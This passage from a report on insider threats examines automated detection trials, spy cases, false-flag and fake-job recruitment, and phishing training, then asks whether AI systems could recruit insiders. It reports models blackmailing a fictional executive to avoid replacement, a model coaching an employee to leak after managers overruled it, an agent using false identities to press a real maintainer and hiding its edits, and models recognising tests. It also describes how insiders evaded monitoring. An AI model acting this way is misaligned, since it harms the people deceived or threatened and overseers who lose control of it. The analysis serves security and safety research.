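If 10 of the 100,000 users are spies and each sets off one genuine alert a year, the middle row gives 10 genuine alerts and 25,000 false ones. About 1 alert in 2,500 concerns a spy. Bayes' rule applies here again, with the added difficulty that the software tests everyone every day. An analyst who has closed thousands of innocent alerts may also close the genuine one out of habit.

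An office will have fewer alerts to follow up if it flags only the most extreme activity, but then it will miss a patient insider who takes two documents a week.

### Staged insiders among real employees

The best public evidence on automated detection comes from Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It was meant to detect insiders just before or after they turned, according to Dark Reading's *Companies, like the federal government, need to maximize the data they collect*.

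One ADAMS team built a prototype called PRODIGAL and tested it on records from about 5,500 employees of an undisclosed business. Commercial software on the employees' computers recorded logins, emails, file use, printing and web browsing, about 1,000 actions per person per day. The researchers received the records with names and other identifying details scrambled.

A separate group, led by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT center, wrote scenarios based on real cases and added the staged actions to the records of suitable employees. The developers learned which employees' records contained staged actions only after submitting their results.

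In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) ranked two months of "user-days", each one person's activity on one day. Only about 0.08% of these contained staged activity. The best accuracy index, the measure the National Research Council used for polygraphs, was 0.979. Comparing each day with the same person's other days worked better than the other comparisons they tried.

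An index of 0.979 is much better than anyone has shown for polygraph screening, but it still leaves a long list to search. If 5,500 people each work 20 days a month, they produce 110,000 user-days. On average, about 2.1% of the ordinary days, or roughly 2,300, would rank above a staged day.

The top of the list matters more to an analyst with limited time. In the best result, staged activity was 65 times as common among the 50 highest-ranked user-days as in the data overall. Two or three of those 50 days contained staged activity, and the other 47 or so were false leads. Picking 50 days at random would have found 0.04 staged ones on average.

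Senator and colleagues saw this as the first stage of a longer process and wrote that analysts often need personnel records, project assignments and working hours to explain odd computer use. If such records let an analyst discard nine in ten of the false leads and none of the genuine ones, about a third of the remaining leads would be genuine. The researchers described the prototype in 2013 as "not yet ready for deployment".

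Later trials used more data and more varied scenarios. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, by Young, Memory and colleagues, covered eight months of monitored activity. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017), by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, covered 16 months and included 54 staged cases based on 28 scenarios. The researchers combined many detectors into one ranking, which came within 5% of the best single detector chosen with hindsight. This ranking also beat detectors designed for particular crimes such as sabotage or fraud. These results are encouraging because a real office doesn't know in advance which crime to look for.

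Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that these trials could not measure the true false-alarm rate. The researchers treated every real employee as innocent, so catching one who was stealing secrets would have counted as a false alarm. Each staged case also lasted no more than a calendar month. CERT had found that two-thirds of known insider cases develop that quickly, but Hanssen and Ana Montes spied for years. A detector that compares people with their own recent behavior may do worse against someone whose spying has become routine.

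### What simulated employees cannot show

Few researchers can get records like these, because companies and agencies keep them private. Older public collections were small, with one containing the typed commands of 50 people and another covering 18 people. CERT therefore released synthetic data, using a program to generate both the ordinary activity of an imaginary workforce and the attacks hidden in it. Much of the later research uses these data.

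One recent method scores short periods of each user's activity and rates the user by the few most suspicious periods. It works well because the attacks in the CERT data are concentrated in a few unusual days. Its best score was 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged cases that are genuine).

Nobody can convert that score into a number of false alerts at a real agency, because precision depends on how common attackers are, and the people who built the data chose that rate. Real employees also share passwords, cover for sick colleagues and search for odd things out of curiosity, and a simulation includes such behavior only if its designers thought of it. Synthetic data are useful for comparing two methods under the same conditions. To find out whether either method works, an agency would have to stage insider attacks on its own network and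 count both the attacks it detected and the hours its staff spent on alerts about other employees.

Ordinary activity is also changing as employees begin to use AI agents, which can search files and move data between programs for them. SC Media's *AI tools pose insider threat risks as integration accelerates* describes demonstrations in which DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, used simple prompts to take company data after 10 to 30 minutes of preparation. DTEX has a commercial interest in the problem, but it is right that investigators may be unable to tell who caused the data to leave if the employer doesn't log what people ask an agent to do.

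### Nathan Laatsch

Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 2019 and worked as an IT specialist in its Insider Threat Division. His job included "enabling user monitoring" on DIA systems, even for employees under secret investigation, according to *Spy-catcher saw “stupid” tech errors others made* (Anderson, 2025).

In early 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government, offered it classified information and said that he disagreed with the Trump administration's values. The Washington Post identified the country as Germany, according to ClearanceJobs. To prove who he was, he attached pictures of two government identity cards with his name and photograph blacked out. The foreign government alerted the United States, and the FBI identified him from details he had left visible, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign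 government* (2026).

An undercover FBI agent posing as a representative of that government then wrote to Laatsch, who copied classified reports by hand at his desk and hid the pages in his socks and lunchbox. On 1 May 2025 he left a thumb drive with nine typed documents in a park in Arlington, Virginia. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, when he delivered more. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026, and a judge is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027. He could receive life in prison.

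Cameras at the DIA filmed the IT specialist folding his notes and putting them in his socks, and a colleague saw him put pages in his lunchbox, according to *Intelligence agency IT specialist charged with attempting to provide classified information* (Mallin, 2025). This was strong evidence, but it came after his email had exposed him. ClearanceJobs notes that the DIA may have installed the camera specifically to watch him. Nothing on the public record suggests that computer monitoring had flagged him before the foreign government reported him.

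Copying by hand avoids the usual triggers because it involves no print job or file transfer. Many of the reports took him 40 to 60 minutes each to copy. Software could have flagged documents that he had no need to read or that stayed open unusually long. Nextgov argues that comparing his behavior with an established baseline would have been more useful than fixed rules. That is plausible, but a technician who maintains monitoring tools has good reasons to open many files, and many loyal employees leave documents open during lunch.

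Laatsch also told the undercover agent that colleagues in his office could hardly open a case on him without his knowledge, because they would have to change his permissions and "I'd notice". An agency can reduce this risk by having a separate team monitor the insider-threat staff on a system those staff cannot see.

Jonathan and Diana Toebbe, who offered US Navy nuclear secrets to Brazil in 2020, were caught in much the same way. Jonathan Toebbe had boasted of avoiding his employer's insider-risk program, and the FBI learned of him because Brazil told the United States. A hostile government would have kept quiet in either case. It is unknown how many insiders have made the same offer to a more receptive country.

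### Whistleblowers and lawful dissent

Laatsch said he was acting on his political values, and a senior Justice Department official replied that disclosing secrets was "not a form of dissent". That is legally correct, but it may be hard for software to distinguish a future leaker from an employee who is lawfully reporting wrongdoing. Both may be angry and gather documents outside their normal work. One PRODIGAL detector, called "Rager", searched messages for outbursts of strong or threatening language that coincided with other unusual activity. A whistleblower who had just discovered a fraud could easily fit that description.

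Agencies have misused monitoring in this way. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the Food and Drug Administration had captured emails that its scientists sent to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. The scientists had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The FDA did this outside the insider-threat system, but with the same kind of software.

*Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011) forbids insider-threat programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The National Insider Threat Task Force (2018) also tells programs to follow the laws on privacy, civil liberties and whistleblowing. These rules restrict what an office may do with an alert, but the software can still flag a protected complaint, and an analyst may have to read the complaint to find out that the law protects it.

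Hiding names offers complainants limited protection, because the details of a complaint often reveal who wrote it. A stronger safeguard would be to bar analysts from opening messages to inspectors general, lawyers or Congress without approval from someone outside the program. This would reduce security only slightly, since a recruited insider is unlikely to send secrets to a handler through an inspector general.

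## Employees deceived into doing harm

Most of the controls described so far are better at finding employees who know they are doing wrong than those who have been deceived. An employee can do serious damage while believing she is helping a colleague, a client or an ally.

CERT, the Carnegie Mellon center that wrote the staged attacks for the PRODIGAL trials, published a definition of the unintentional insider threat in 2013. It covers a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access to an organisation's network, system or data. Through action or inaction "without malicious intent", this person harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information or systems. Substantially raising the chance of serious harm later also counts, so an employee who leaves an unencrypted laptop on a train could meet the definition even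 if nobody opens it. A later version added the word "unwittingly" and extended the definition to other assets, including financial systems.

The definition covers both careless and deceived people. It fits a false-flag recruit much less well, because she knowingly helps an outsider but is wrong about who the outsider is.

| | Careless mistake | Deceived employee | False-flag recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
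| Example | Emails a file to the wrong address | Gives her password to someone posing as the IT department | Passes secrets to a man she wrongly thinks works for an ally |
| Does an outsider prompt the act? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does she think the act is allowed? | Usually, if she thinks about it at all | Yes | No |
| Does she have something to hide? | Only once she notices the mistake | No | Yes |

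### Recruitment under a false flag

A false-flag recruiter pretends to work for a country or cause that the target would rather help than the real one. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, described a case from the 1960s in his memoirs. One of his agents courted a devoutly Catholic woman, an interpreter at a NATO military headquarters in France, and told her he was a Dane working for Danish military intelligence. When her conscience troubled her and she wanted to confess, Wolf's service supplied a man to play a Danish priest. Wolf had an interest in making his service look clever, but the story shows how much trouble a service may take to keep up the deception.

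An investigator looking for communist sympathies would have learned nothing useful about the interpreter. But she knew she was giving NATO's information to someone not entitled to it, so a polygraph question about unauthorised disclosures might have worried her, while one about helping the Soviet bloc would not have. This is a good reason for security offices to ask about all foreign contacts, including those with allies.

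East German officers in West Germany often took the names of dead people and learned an invented life history. One, who called himself Peter Kraus, arrived in Bonn in 1965 and said he was an engineer just back from South Africa. His task was to recruit secretaries in government ministries, and in June 1966 he became the handler of Helge Berger, a chief secretary at the foreign ministry. According to the NZ Herald, Wolf's service often chose men for this work more for their friendliness and emotional intelligence than for their looks. By the end of the 1980s it had at least 40 women recruited this way in the West German government. Some of them knew which country they were helping, so not all were false-flag recruits.

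Recruits can also know which country they are dealing with but be mistaken about who their contact is. A Swedish freelance journalist named König befriended an East German journalist at East Germany's cultural centre, which led to an invitation to Rostock. On the ferry he met an East German official whom he only later understood to be an agent of the Stasi, the security ministry, according to The Local's *Stasi spy has 'no regrets'* (2007). He still had no regrets when the newspaper interviewed him, and said he had been "on the side of the weak". The deception mattered a great deal for someone like the NATO interpreter, but little for König, who would probably have helped anyway.

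### Fake recruiters and consultancies

In June 2026 the domestic security agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that Chinese military intelligence was using fake job advertisements to recruit people with access to sensitive information. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* put the number of advertisements in the thousands.

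The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* describes the usual approach. An intelligence officer posing as a consultant advertises for a defense or foreign-policy analyst on a site such as LinkedIn or Upwork, then ranks the applicants by their likely access to secrets. Any interview is online. The successful applicant writes a trial report on a topic such as China's relations with a neighbor. The recruiter then says the client needs "more privileged information" for the next report, and moves the conversation to an encrypted app. The applicant receives a few hundred to several thousand dollars for each report, often from the account of someone they have never met.

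An analyst who writes the first report from public sources may believe she has found consulting work. If she puts secrets in the fourth report, she knows she is breaking the rules, though she may still think the client is a company. She has gone from being deceived to being a recruited insider without anyone asking her outright to spy. Some recruiters never say whom they work for, which lets the recruit claim she didn't know.

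A week after the warning, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized 13 websites of fake consultancies set up since November 2023. The operators had used stolen identities, AI-generated photographs, and contracts with confidentiality clauses to make the companies look real. One company's supposed staff had the names of characters from the comedy *Anchorman*, according to *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The operators have denied that any foreign government was involved, and the government's account rests on an affidavit and has not been tested at trial.

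NDTV's *Chinese Spies Using Fake Jobs On LinkedIn To Get US Government Information*, which relays a CNN investigation, reports that Max Lesser, an analyst at the think tank, has found more than 100 other web domains with similar features. This doesn't prove that the same people run them. But setting up such a site is cheap, and advertising a job saves recruiters much of the search for targets. In 2018 Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean working for Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a fake company. About 90% of the résumés he received came from American military and government staff with clearances.

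DCSA published two sets of figures on foreign approaches to cleared companies in 2026. In the January edition (DCSA, 2026), résumé submissions were most common (28% of incidents), followed by approaches to experts (21%). In the September edition, approaches to experts were most common, at 28%. Mondaq (2026) reported that the top methods of contact in that edition were email (30%), academic résumés (15%) and web forms (14%). East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 48% of reports, up from 43%.

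These figures show that approaches to experts are common, but not how many come from fake consultancies, because the category also includes peer reviews and conference invitations. Someone who submits a résumé is usually trying to join the company, not offering its staff a job. The figures also rely on people reporting suspicious contacts, so they would miss an engineer who believed a fake client was real.

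### Phishing training at a hospital system

Phishing is a smaller-scale deception in which an attacker sends a message that tricks the recipient into clicking a harmful link or typing in a password. Researchers can test employees with harmless fake phishing messages, so there is much better evidence on whether training helps against phishing than against fake recruiters.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of fake phishing messages that UC San Diego Health sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned the employees to five groups. People in the control group who clicked on the link saw only an error page. The other groups saw one of four kinds of training, either a static page or an interactive exercise, with advice that was general or specific to the message.

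On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The wording of the message mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but nearly 31% clicked on one about a change to vacation policy. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth, so many who ignored early messages fell for later ones.

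The hospital's annual security course didn't seem to help either. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. This comparison can't show whether the course is better than no course, because every employee in the study was supposed to take it.

The training had a weak effect partly because few people paid attention to it. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital let the fake messages through its email filters and counted every click as a failure, even though some people might have stopped before typing a password. The click rates therefore overstate how often real attacks would succeed, but the comparison between trained and untrained staff is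 still fair.

A small reduction in clicks does little to protect an organisation when the attacker needs only one. If a message fools 10% of people and 50 employees receive it, the chance that at least one falls for it is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%, assuming they react independently. Cutting the rate to 8.3% lowers that chance only to 98.7%.

Other trials have compared messages written by AI with messages written by people. In 2023 IBM's security staff sent about 1,600 employees of a healthcare company a phishing email written either by the staff or by ChatGPT. About 14% clicked on the human version and 11% on the AI version, but the staff said their email took about 16 hours to prepare and ChatGPT's took five minutes. Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested personalised emails on 101 volunteers in 2024. An AI system that researched its targets and wrote the emails without help got 54% of recipients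 to click, the same as human experts, while ordinary spam got 12%.

Heiding's experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI system and the experts. Both trials also used models that are now well out of date. The time saved may matter more than the click rates, because it lets an attacker write a separate message for every employee instead of choosing a few important targets.

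### An AI agent's bad advice at Meta

In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without the colleague's permission. The answer was wrong. An employee followed it, which exposed large amounts of company and user data for over two hours to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives this account, citing The Information. Meta confirmed that there had been an incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

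Nobody recruited the engineer, and nothing in the published account suggests that the agent was trying to expose the data or that anyone had told it to. The AI agents in the next section, by contrast, deceived people for their own ends. In CERT's terms the exposure was an accident, caused by an employee's ordinary trust in a plausible answer.

The incident still matters for security because the agent did not need access to the data. Nik Kairinos, whose company sells AI safety software, told ITPro that it "just needed a human to trust its output". An AI system deliberately trying to expose the data could have posted the same answer, and the engineer would have had no more reason to doubt it.

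### Why loyalty checks and polygraphs miss deceived people

A background investigation of the Meta engineer would presumably have found nothing relevant. The adjudicative guidelines cover divided loyalties, debts and secrets that somebody could exploit, but a person with none of these can still believe a convincing email.

A polygraph has the same problem, because a deceived employee can sincerely deny giving information to anyone unauthorized. She would pass even a perfect lie detector test. The duty to report elicitation attempts doesn't help until she recognizes one.

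The hospital's results suggest that security offices couldn't solve this problem by screening out people who are easy to deceive. More than half of the staff clicked on at least one phishing message within eight months. An employer can't refuse to hire half of its applicants, and the rest might fall for the next message. Screening for spies has the opposite problem, because spies are so rare that nearly everyone a test flags is innocent.

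Computer monitoring has a better chance of detecting deceived employees because it tracks what people do rather than what they intend. If one copies a thousand files for someone posing as an auditor, the software may flag the copying just as it would if a spy had done it. But if an employee changes one setting as part of her normal job, the change may not look unusual.

### Checks that do not depend on suspicion

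**Confirming a request through a second channel** is the most direct defense against impostors. In July 2026 Alex Engler, a former White House official, received an invitation, apparently from another former official, Lynne Parker, to join an AI policy project. He found it slightly "off", checked with others in the field and realized the sender was an impostor, according to Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. The security company Proofpoint attributed the messages to Chinese hackers.

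Engler checked because he was suspicious, and a better impostor might not have made him suspicious. An organisation can avoid relying on suspicion by requiring a check for every request of a certain kind, such as a password reset or the release of a sensitive file. The employee has to find the phone number in the staff directory, since an impostor can supply one that he answers himself. Calling a fake consultancy is useless for the same reason. Holden Triplett, a former counterintelligence director at the National Security Council, has suggested that the government offer to vet companies on behalf of former employees before they accept work. This could help people who have lost their jobs and no longer have a security office to ask.

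**Limited permissions** reduce the harm when a deception succeeds. An employee who can open only the files for her own project can't hand over everyone else's, whether she is careless, deceived or a spy. Limited permissions are therefore the most broadly useful of these measures, though they are less convenient and don't protect the files the employee needs for her job. At Meta, a system that prevented one engineer from exposing so much data at once would have helped regardless of where the bad advice came from.

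A second approver can catch a harmful act before it happens, but only by examining the request independently. If two people would each miss 20% of fraudulent requests and they judge independently, both will miss 4%. If the second trusts the first, 20% will still get through. The same problem arises if both ask the same AI system whether a change is safe. Organisations should save second approval for a few dangerous actions, because people who approve fifty requests a day will stop reading them.

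**Blame-free reporting** helps after an employee has been deceived. She is often the first person who could notice that something was wrong, and an hour's warning may be enough to change a password or cut off access. She is more likely to speak up if she won't lose her job for it. UC San Diego Health told its staff that their results in the phishing tests would not affect their employment.

It is harder to promise leniency to deceived employees who hold clearances. The Five Eyes bulletin on fake recruiters asks people who think they have been targeted to contact their security office, but it also warns that earlier cases have ended in prosecutions, lost jobs and revoked clearances. An analyst who has been paid for two harmless reports might keep quiet, which gives the recruiter a secret to use against her. A security office could promise not to punish anyone for having been fooled, while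 still punishing people who knowingly gave away secrets. Some guilty recruits would then claim they had been fooled too. Investigators could check that claim against the recruiter's messages. Someone whose client kept asking for "non-public" information and raised the fee each time she supplied it had good reason to know something was wrong.

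## Whether an AI can recruit an insider

The main experiments and incident reports from 2025 and 2026 record no confirmed case of an AI system recruiting an insider for ends its operators did not intend. Such a case may still have happened, since an employer might keep it secret and the insider might never learn that the instructions came from a machine. But there is evidence that AI systems can do parts of a recruiter's job, including persuading, threatening, deceiving and paying people.

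An AI agent might try to recruit an employee only because it needs a password to finish a task, even if it doesn't want anything in the way a person does. But if a criminal tells a chatbot to write to the employee, the criminal is the handler and the chatbot is only a tool.

### Persuading strangers in a short chat

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments on 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. Most of the team came from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

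In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a human or an AI system that argued for the proposal, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many more points each group of human persuaders moved people than the control chats did, and how many more points AI moved people than that group did.

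| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

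The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders in every group except the ordinary workers could win up to £1,000. AI was still more persuasive than each group on average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could rarely tell when their partner was making things up.

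In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chats, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say they believe, at least when it costs them no more than £1.

Most of the effect then faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the political chats. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. A handler needs a recruit to stay committed for longer than that, but also keeps in touch with the recruit. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain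 or increase the effect.

### Attachment to chatbots and Blake Lemoine

Human recruiters often build a relationship before they ask for anything. The participants in these experiments were talking to strangers, and the researchers note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader already knows. An AI companion that an employee talks to every night might have more influence than a stranger does in 14 minutes, but these experiments didn't test that.

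Some people become attached to chatbots. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. The study didn't test whether a dependent user would break an employer's rules for a chatbot.

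One employee broke his employer's rules on behalf of an AI system. Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer whose job included testing LaMDA, an early chatbot system, for hateful language. He became convinced that it was sentient. In April 2022 he took his case to Google executives, who rejected it. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaching confidentiality, and he then published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. He also said it had asked him to find it a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home to talk to it. Google fired him in July, saying he had broken its data security rules.

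Nobody has shown that LaMDA intended any of this. A language model produces text that fits the conversation, and Lemoine asked leading questions. For example, he told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. He was more like a spy who volunteers than one whom a foreign service recruits. Volunteers are still a concern, since they make up more than half of the American spies in Herbig's database. A chatbot might gain a helper without trying to, if a user decided that it needed help.

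Lemoine also acted openly, under his own name, and risked his job but not a long prison sentence. A recruited insider has to keep working normally while hiding a serious crime.

### A model that coached an employee

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a model came closer to recruiting someone. Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an office assistant in a fictional version of Anthropic, the AI company that made it. The model found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate the safety of a new product. It raised the problem with managers, who told it to drop the matter.

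After the product launched, the model tried to email outside auditors, but the company's system blocked the message. It then approached a nervous junior researcher. It gave her access to the evidence, told her that outsiders were relying on the false claim and offered her every document it had if she decided to act. It also warned her about the risks and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. She eventually posted an innocent-sounding technical question, which the model had helped her write, where researchers from other companies would see it.

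Clyde Conrad's recruitment of Roderick Ramsay also began with small favours. But another AI model played the junior researcher, and a real employee might have refused or gone straight to her manager. The researchers had also searched for situations in which models misbehave. The recruiting model was trying to correct a false safety claim, and many people who would never help a spy would help with that.

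It is unclear how often models would do this. In 9 of 260 runs of the scenario with 13 models, the model itself sent confidential information outside the company. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to count the runs in which a model coached the employee instead.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether 16 models from several developers would use blackmail. Each model was given the job of monitoring email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that day with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 79% for DeepSeek-R1 and 9% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

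The researchers arranged the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way the model could achieve its goal. Models did not misbehave when they faced no replacement and no conflict over goals. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behavior by a model in real use. The executive was fictional, so the tests measured whether models would make threats but not whether a person would give in to them.

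Newer models do much better on these tests. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in them. The company attributes this partly to training in which models explain why some actions are better than others. *From 8B to frontier*, an independent study of 22 models, found that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic behaved harmfully in 0% to 1% of runs, even when told that no human would review their actions. It found no such improvement in DeepSeek V3.2.

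Models may get a perfect score partly because they recognise the test. In its safety report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic did not trust the model's results because the model often said that it was being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which repeated two of the scenarios, concluded that a real test would need harder and less public ones. The 96% figure is out of date for the leading models, but nobody knows the true rate for their successors outside a test.

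AI agents have also put pressure on real people. Lynch and colleagues mention an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to a piece of free software. The attack was meant to make him change his mind. The agent used public criticism rather than a secret, but like a blackmailer, it was trying to control how someone used their authority over a system.

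### False identities and a real software maintainer

The clearest real attempt at deception happened in July 2026, during an AISI test of AI models' hacking skills. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models, giving them open internet access and switching off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

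In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The investigation found that no real-world harm resulted.

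Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It had a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt led agents to believe they could solve it only by going beyond the rules. AISI is not sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the exercise was fictional. The institute saw no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive people in a later simulated version of the test.

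If the maintainer had approved the code, he would have been an unwitting insider rather than a recruited one. The difference hardly matters for the agent's purposes, since the code would have gone in either way. Deception also spares an AI system the hardest part of recruitment, getting someone to knowingly commit a crime. Even an unintentional mistake by an AI agent led an engineer at Meta to expose data.

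### Paying people for small jobs

AI agents can already offer people money. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents advertise for people to do tasks in the physical world. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, reported more than 11,000 advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington. It also described an agent helping to run a convention that detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

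Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 of the site's paid tasks and found that software had posted 99 of them, rather than someone using the web page. A person may have written the software's instructions and chosen the task, so the 99 may include tasks that AI agents didn't think of themselves. Some tasks on the site involved impersonation or fraud with login details.

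It is also unclear how much work people find through the site. A reporter who spent two days looking for jobs there earned nothing (Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026)).

These sources describe odd jobs for strangers, and none describes an agent paying an employee to betray an employer. To do that, an agent would need money that its operator didn't watch closely and a way to find someone with the right access. The fake consultancies that the FBI closed in 2026 found such people by advertising for analysts. An AI agent could in principle place the same advertisements and commission the same reports, and an applicant who never met the client would have little reason to suspect it was a machine.

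### How far this is from recruitment

A recruited insider usually has to keep a secret for months or years. He has to lie to colleagues and perhaps to his family, and someone has to keep him committed when he gets frightened. An AI recruiter would also have to stay in contact that whole time without its operator noticing or shutting it down. By comparison, the political chats lasted 14 minutes, and the unauthorised activity at AISI lasted four days.

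The insider also risks prison. Ana Montes was sentenced to 25 years, while the people who talked to AI about charity could lose at most £1. Nobody can infer from such small donations how many people would accept a risk like hers, and no ethics committee would allow an experiment to find out. Someone deceived by an AI system doesn't knowingly accept that risk, which is another reason to expect deception to work sooner than open recruitment.

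Finally, a recruiter needs someone with access. Most of the people in these studies had no access that mattered. The executive was fictional, and the junior researcher was a machine. Lemoine had real access, but no model is known to have set out to recruit him. The software maintainer could have granted an agent's request but refused.

A sceptic can fairly say that every result stops short of recruitment. The effects of persuasion fade, the leading models have largely stopped blackmailing people in tests, and the worst real incident failed even with safety filters off. Levy and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, expect that today's leading models will very rarely try to manipulate people unless someone prompts them to. Intelligence services, which have money, patience and officers who can meet people in person, still find recruitment difficult.

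Someone more worried could answer that a recruiter doesn't need to succeed with the average person. If an AI system approached 100,000 employees and only 1 in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have ten recruits. But if 1% reported the approach, security offices would receive 1,000 reports. The system could attract less attention by talking to a few people at length instead. It could also combine the abilities that these studies tested separately, using a false identity to start the conversation, good arguments to continue it and money to reward the first favor.

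For their September 2026 paper, Levy and colleagues surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed widely about which persuasion scenarios were riskiest.

On present evidence, an AI system is more likely to trick an employee into one harmful act than to run a spy for years. In the AISI incident, an agent tried to trick a real person into such an act, while the evidence that an AI could run a spy comes from simulations and short conversations. This assessment could change quickly, because the newest models in these studies are only months old and nobody has published a test of persuasion over a period of months.

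## Testing the controls against an AI recruiter

There is no confirmed case to study, so this section tests the controls on three invented employees. All three hold Top Secret clearances, have passed a counterintelligence polygraph and work on monitored networks. No foreign government is involved, and nobody intended the AI systems to recruit anyone.

- **The analyst** talks to a commercial chatbot every evening and has come to believe that it deserves protection. Her agency has secretly tested the same model and plans to stop using it. She takes the classified test results home and types them into the chat.
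- **The planner** schedules military transport and writes reports in his spare time for what he believes is a small consultancy. An AI agent invented the consultancy to get information it needs for a task. His early reports drew on public sources, but the latest contains classified details.
- **The technician** maintains a classified network. An AI agent on the same network poses as a colleague and asks him to approve a software change. He approves it, which lets the agent read files it should not see.

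The analyst and the planner are recruited insiders, although the planner is wrong about whom he is helping. The technician is an unwitting insider.

### What each control could observe

| Control | Analyst, convinced | Planner, paid | Technician, deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance decision | Nothing, unless she already had the attachment and mentioned it | Debts he already had | Nothing relevant |
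| Polygraph | Taking documents home, if she reacts | Disclosing secrets, if he reacts | Nothing, because he answers truthfully |
| Record checks | Nothing | Possibly the payments | Nothing |
| Colleagues | Changed views, interest in files outside her work | Outside work, extra money | The odd request, if he mentions it |
| Computer monitoring | Opening or copying files she doesn't need | Opening or copying files he doesn't need | The change itself and what the agent does next |

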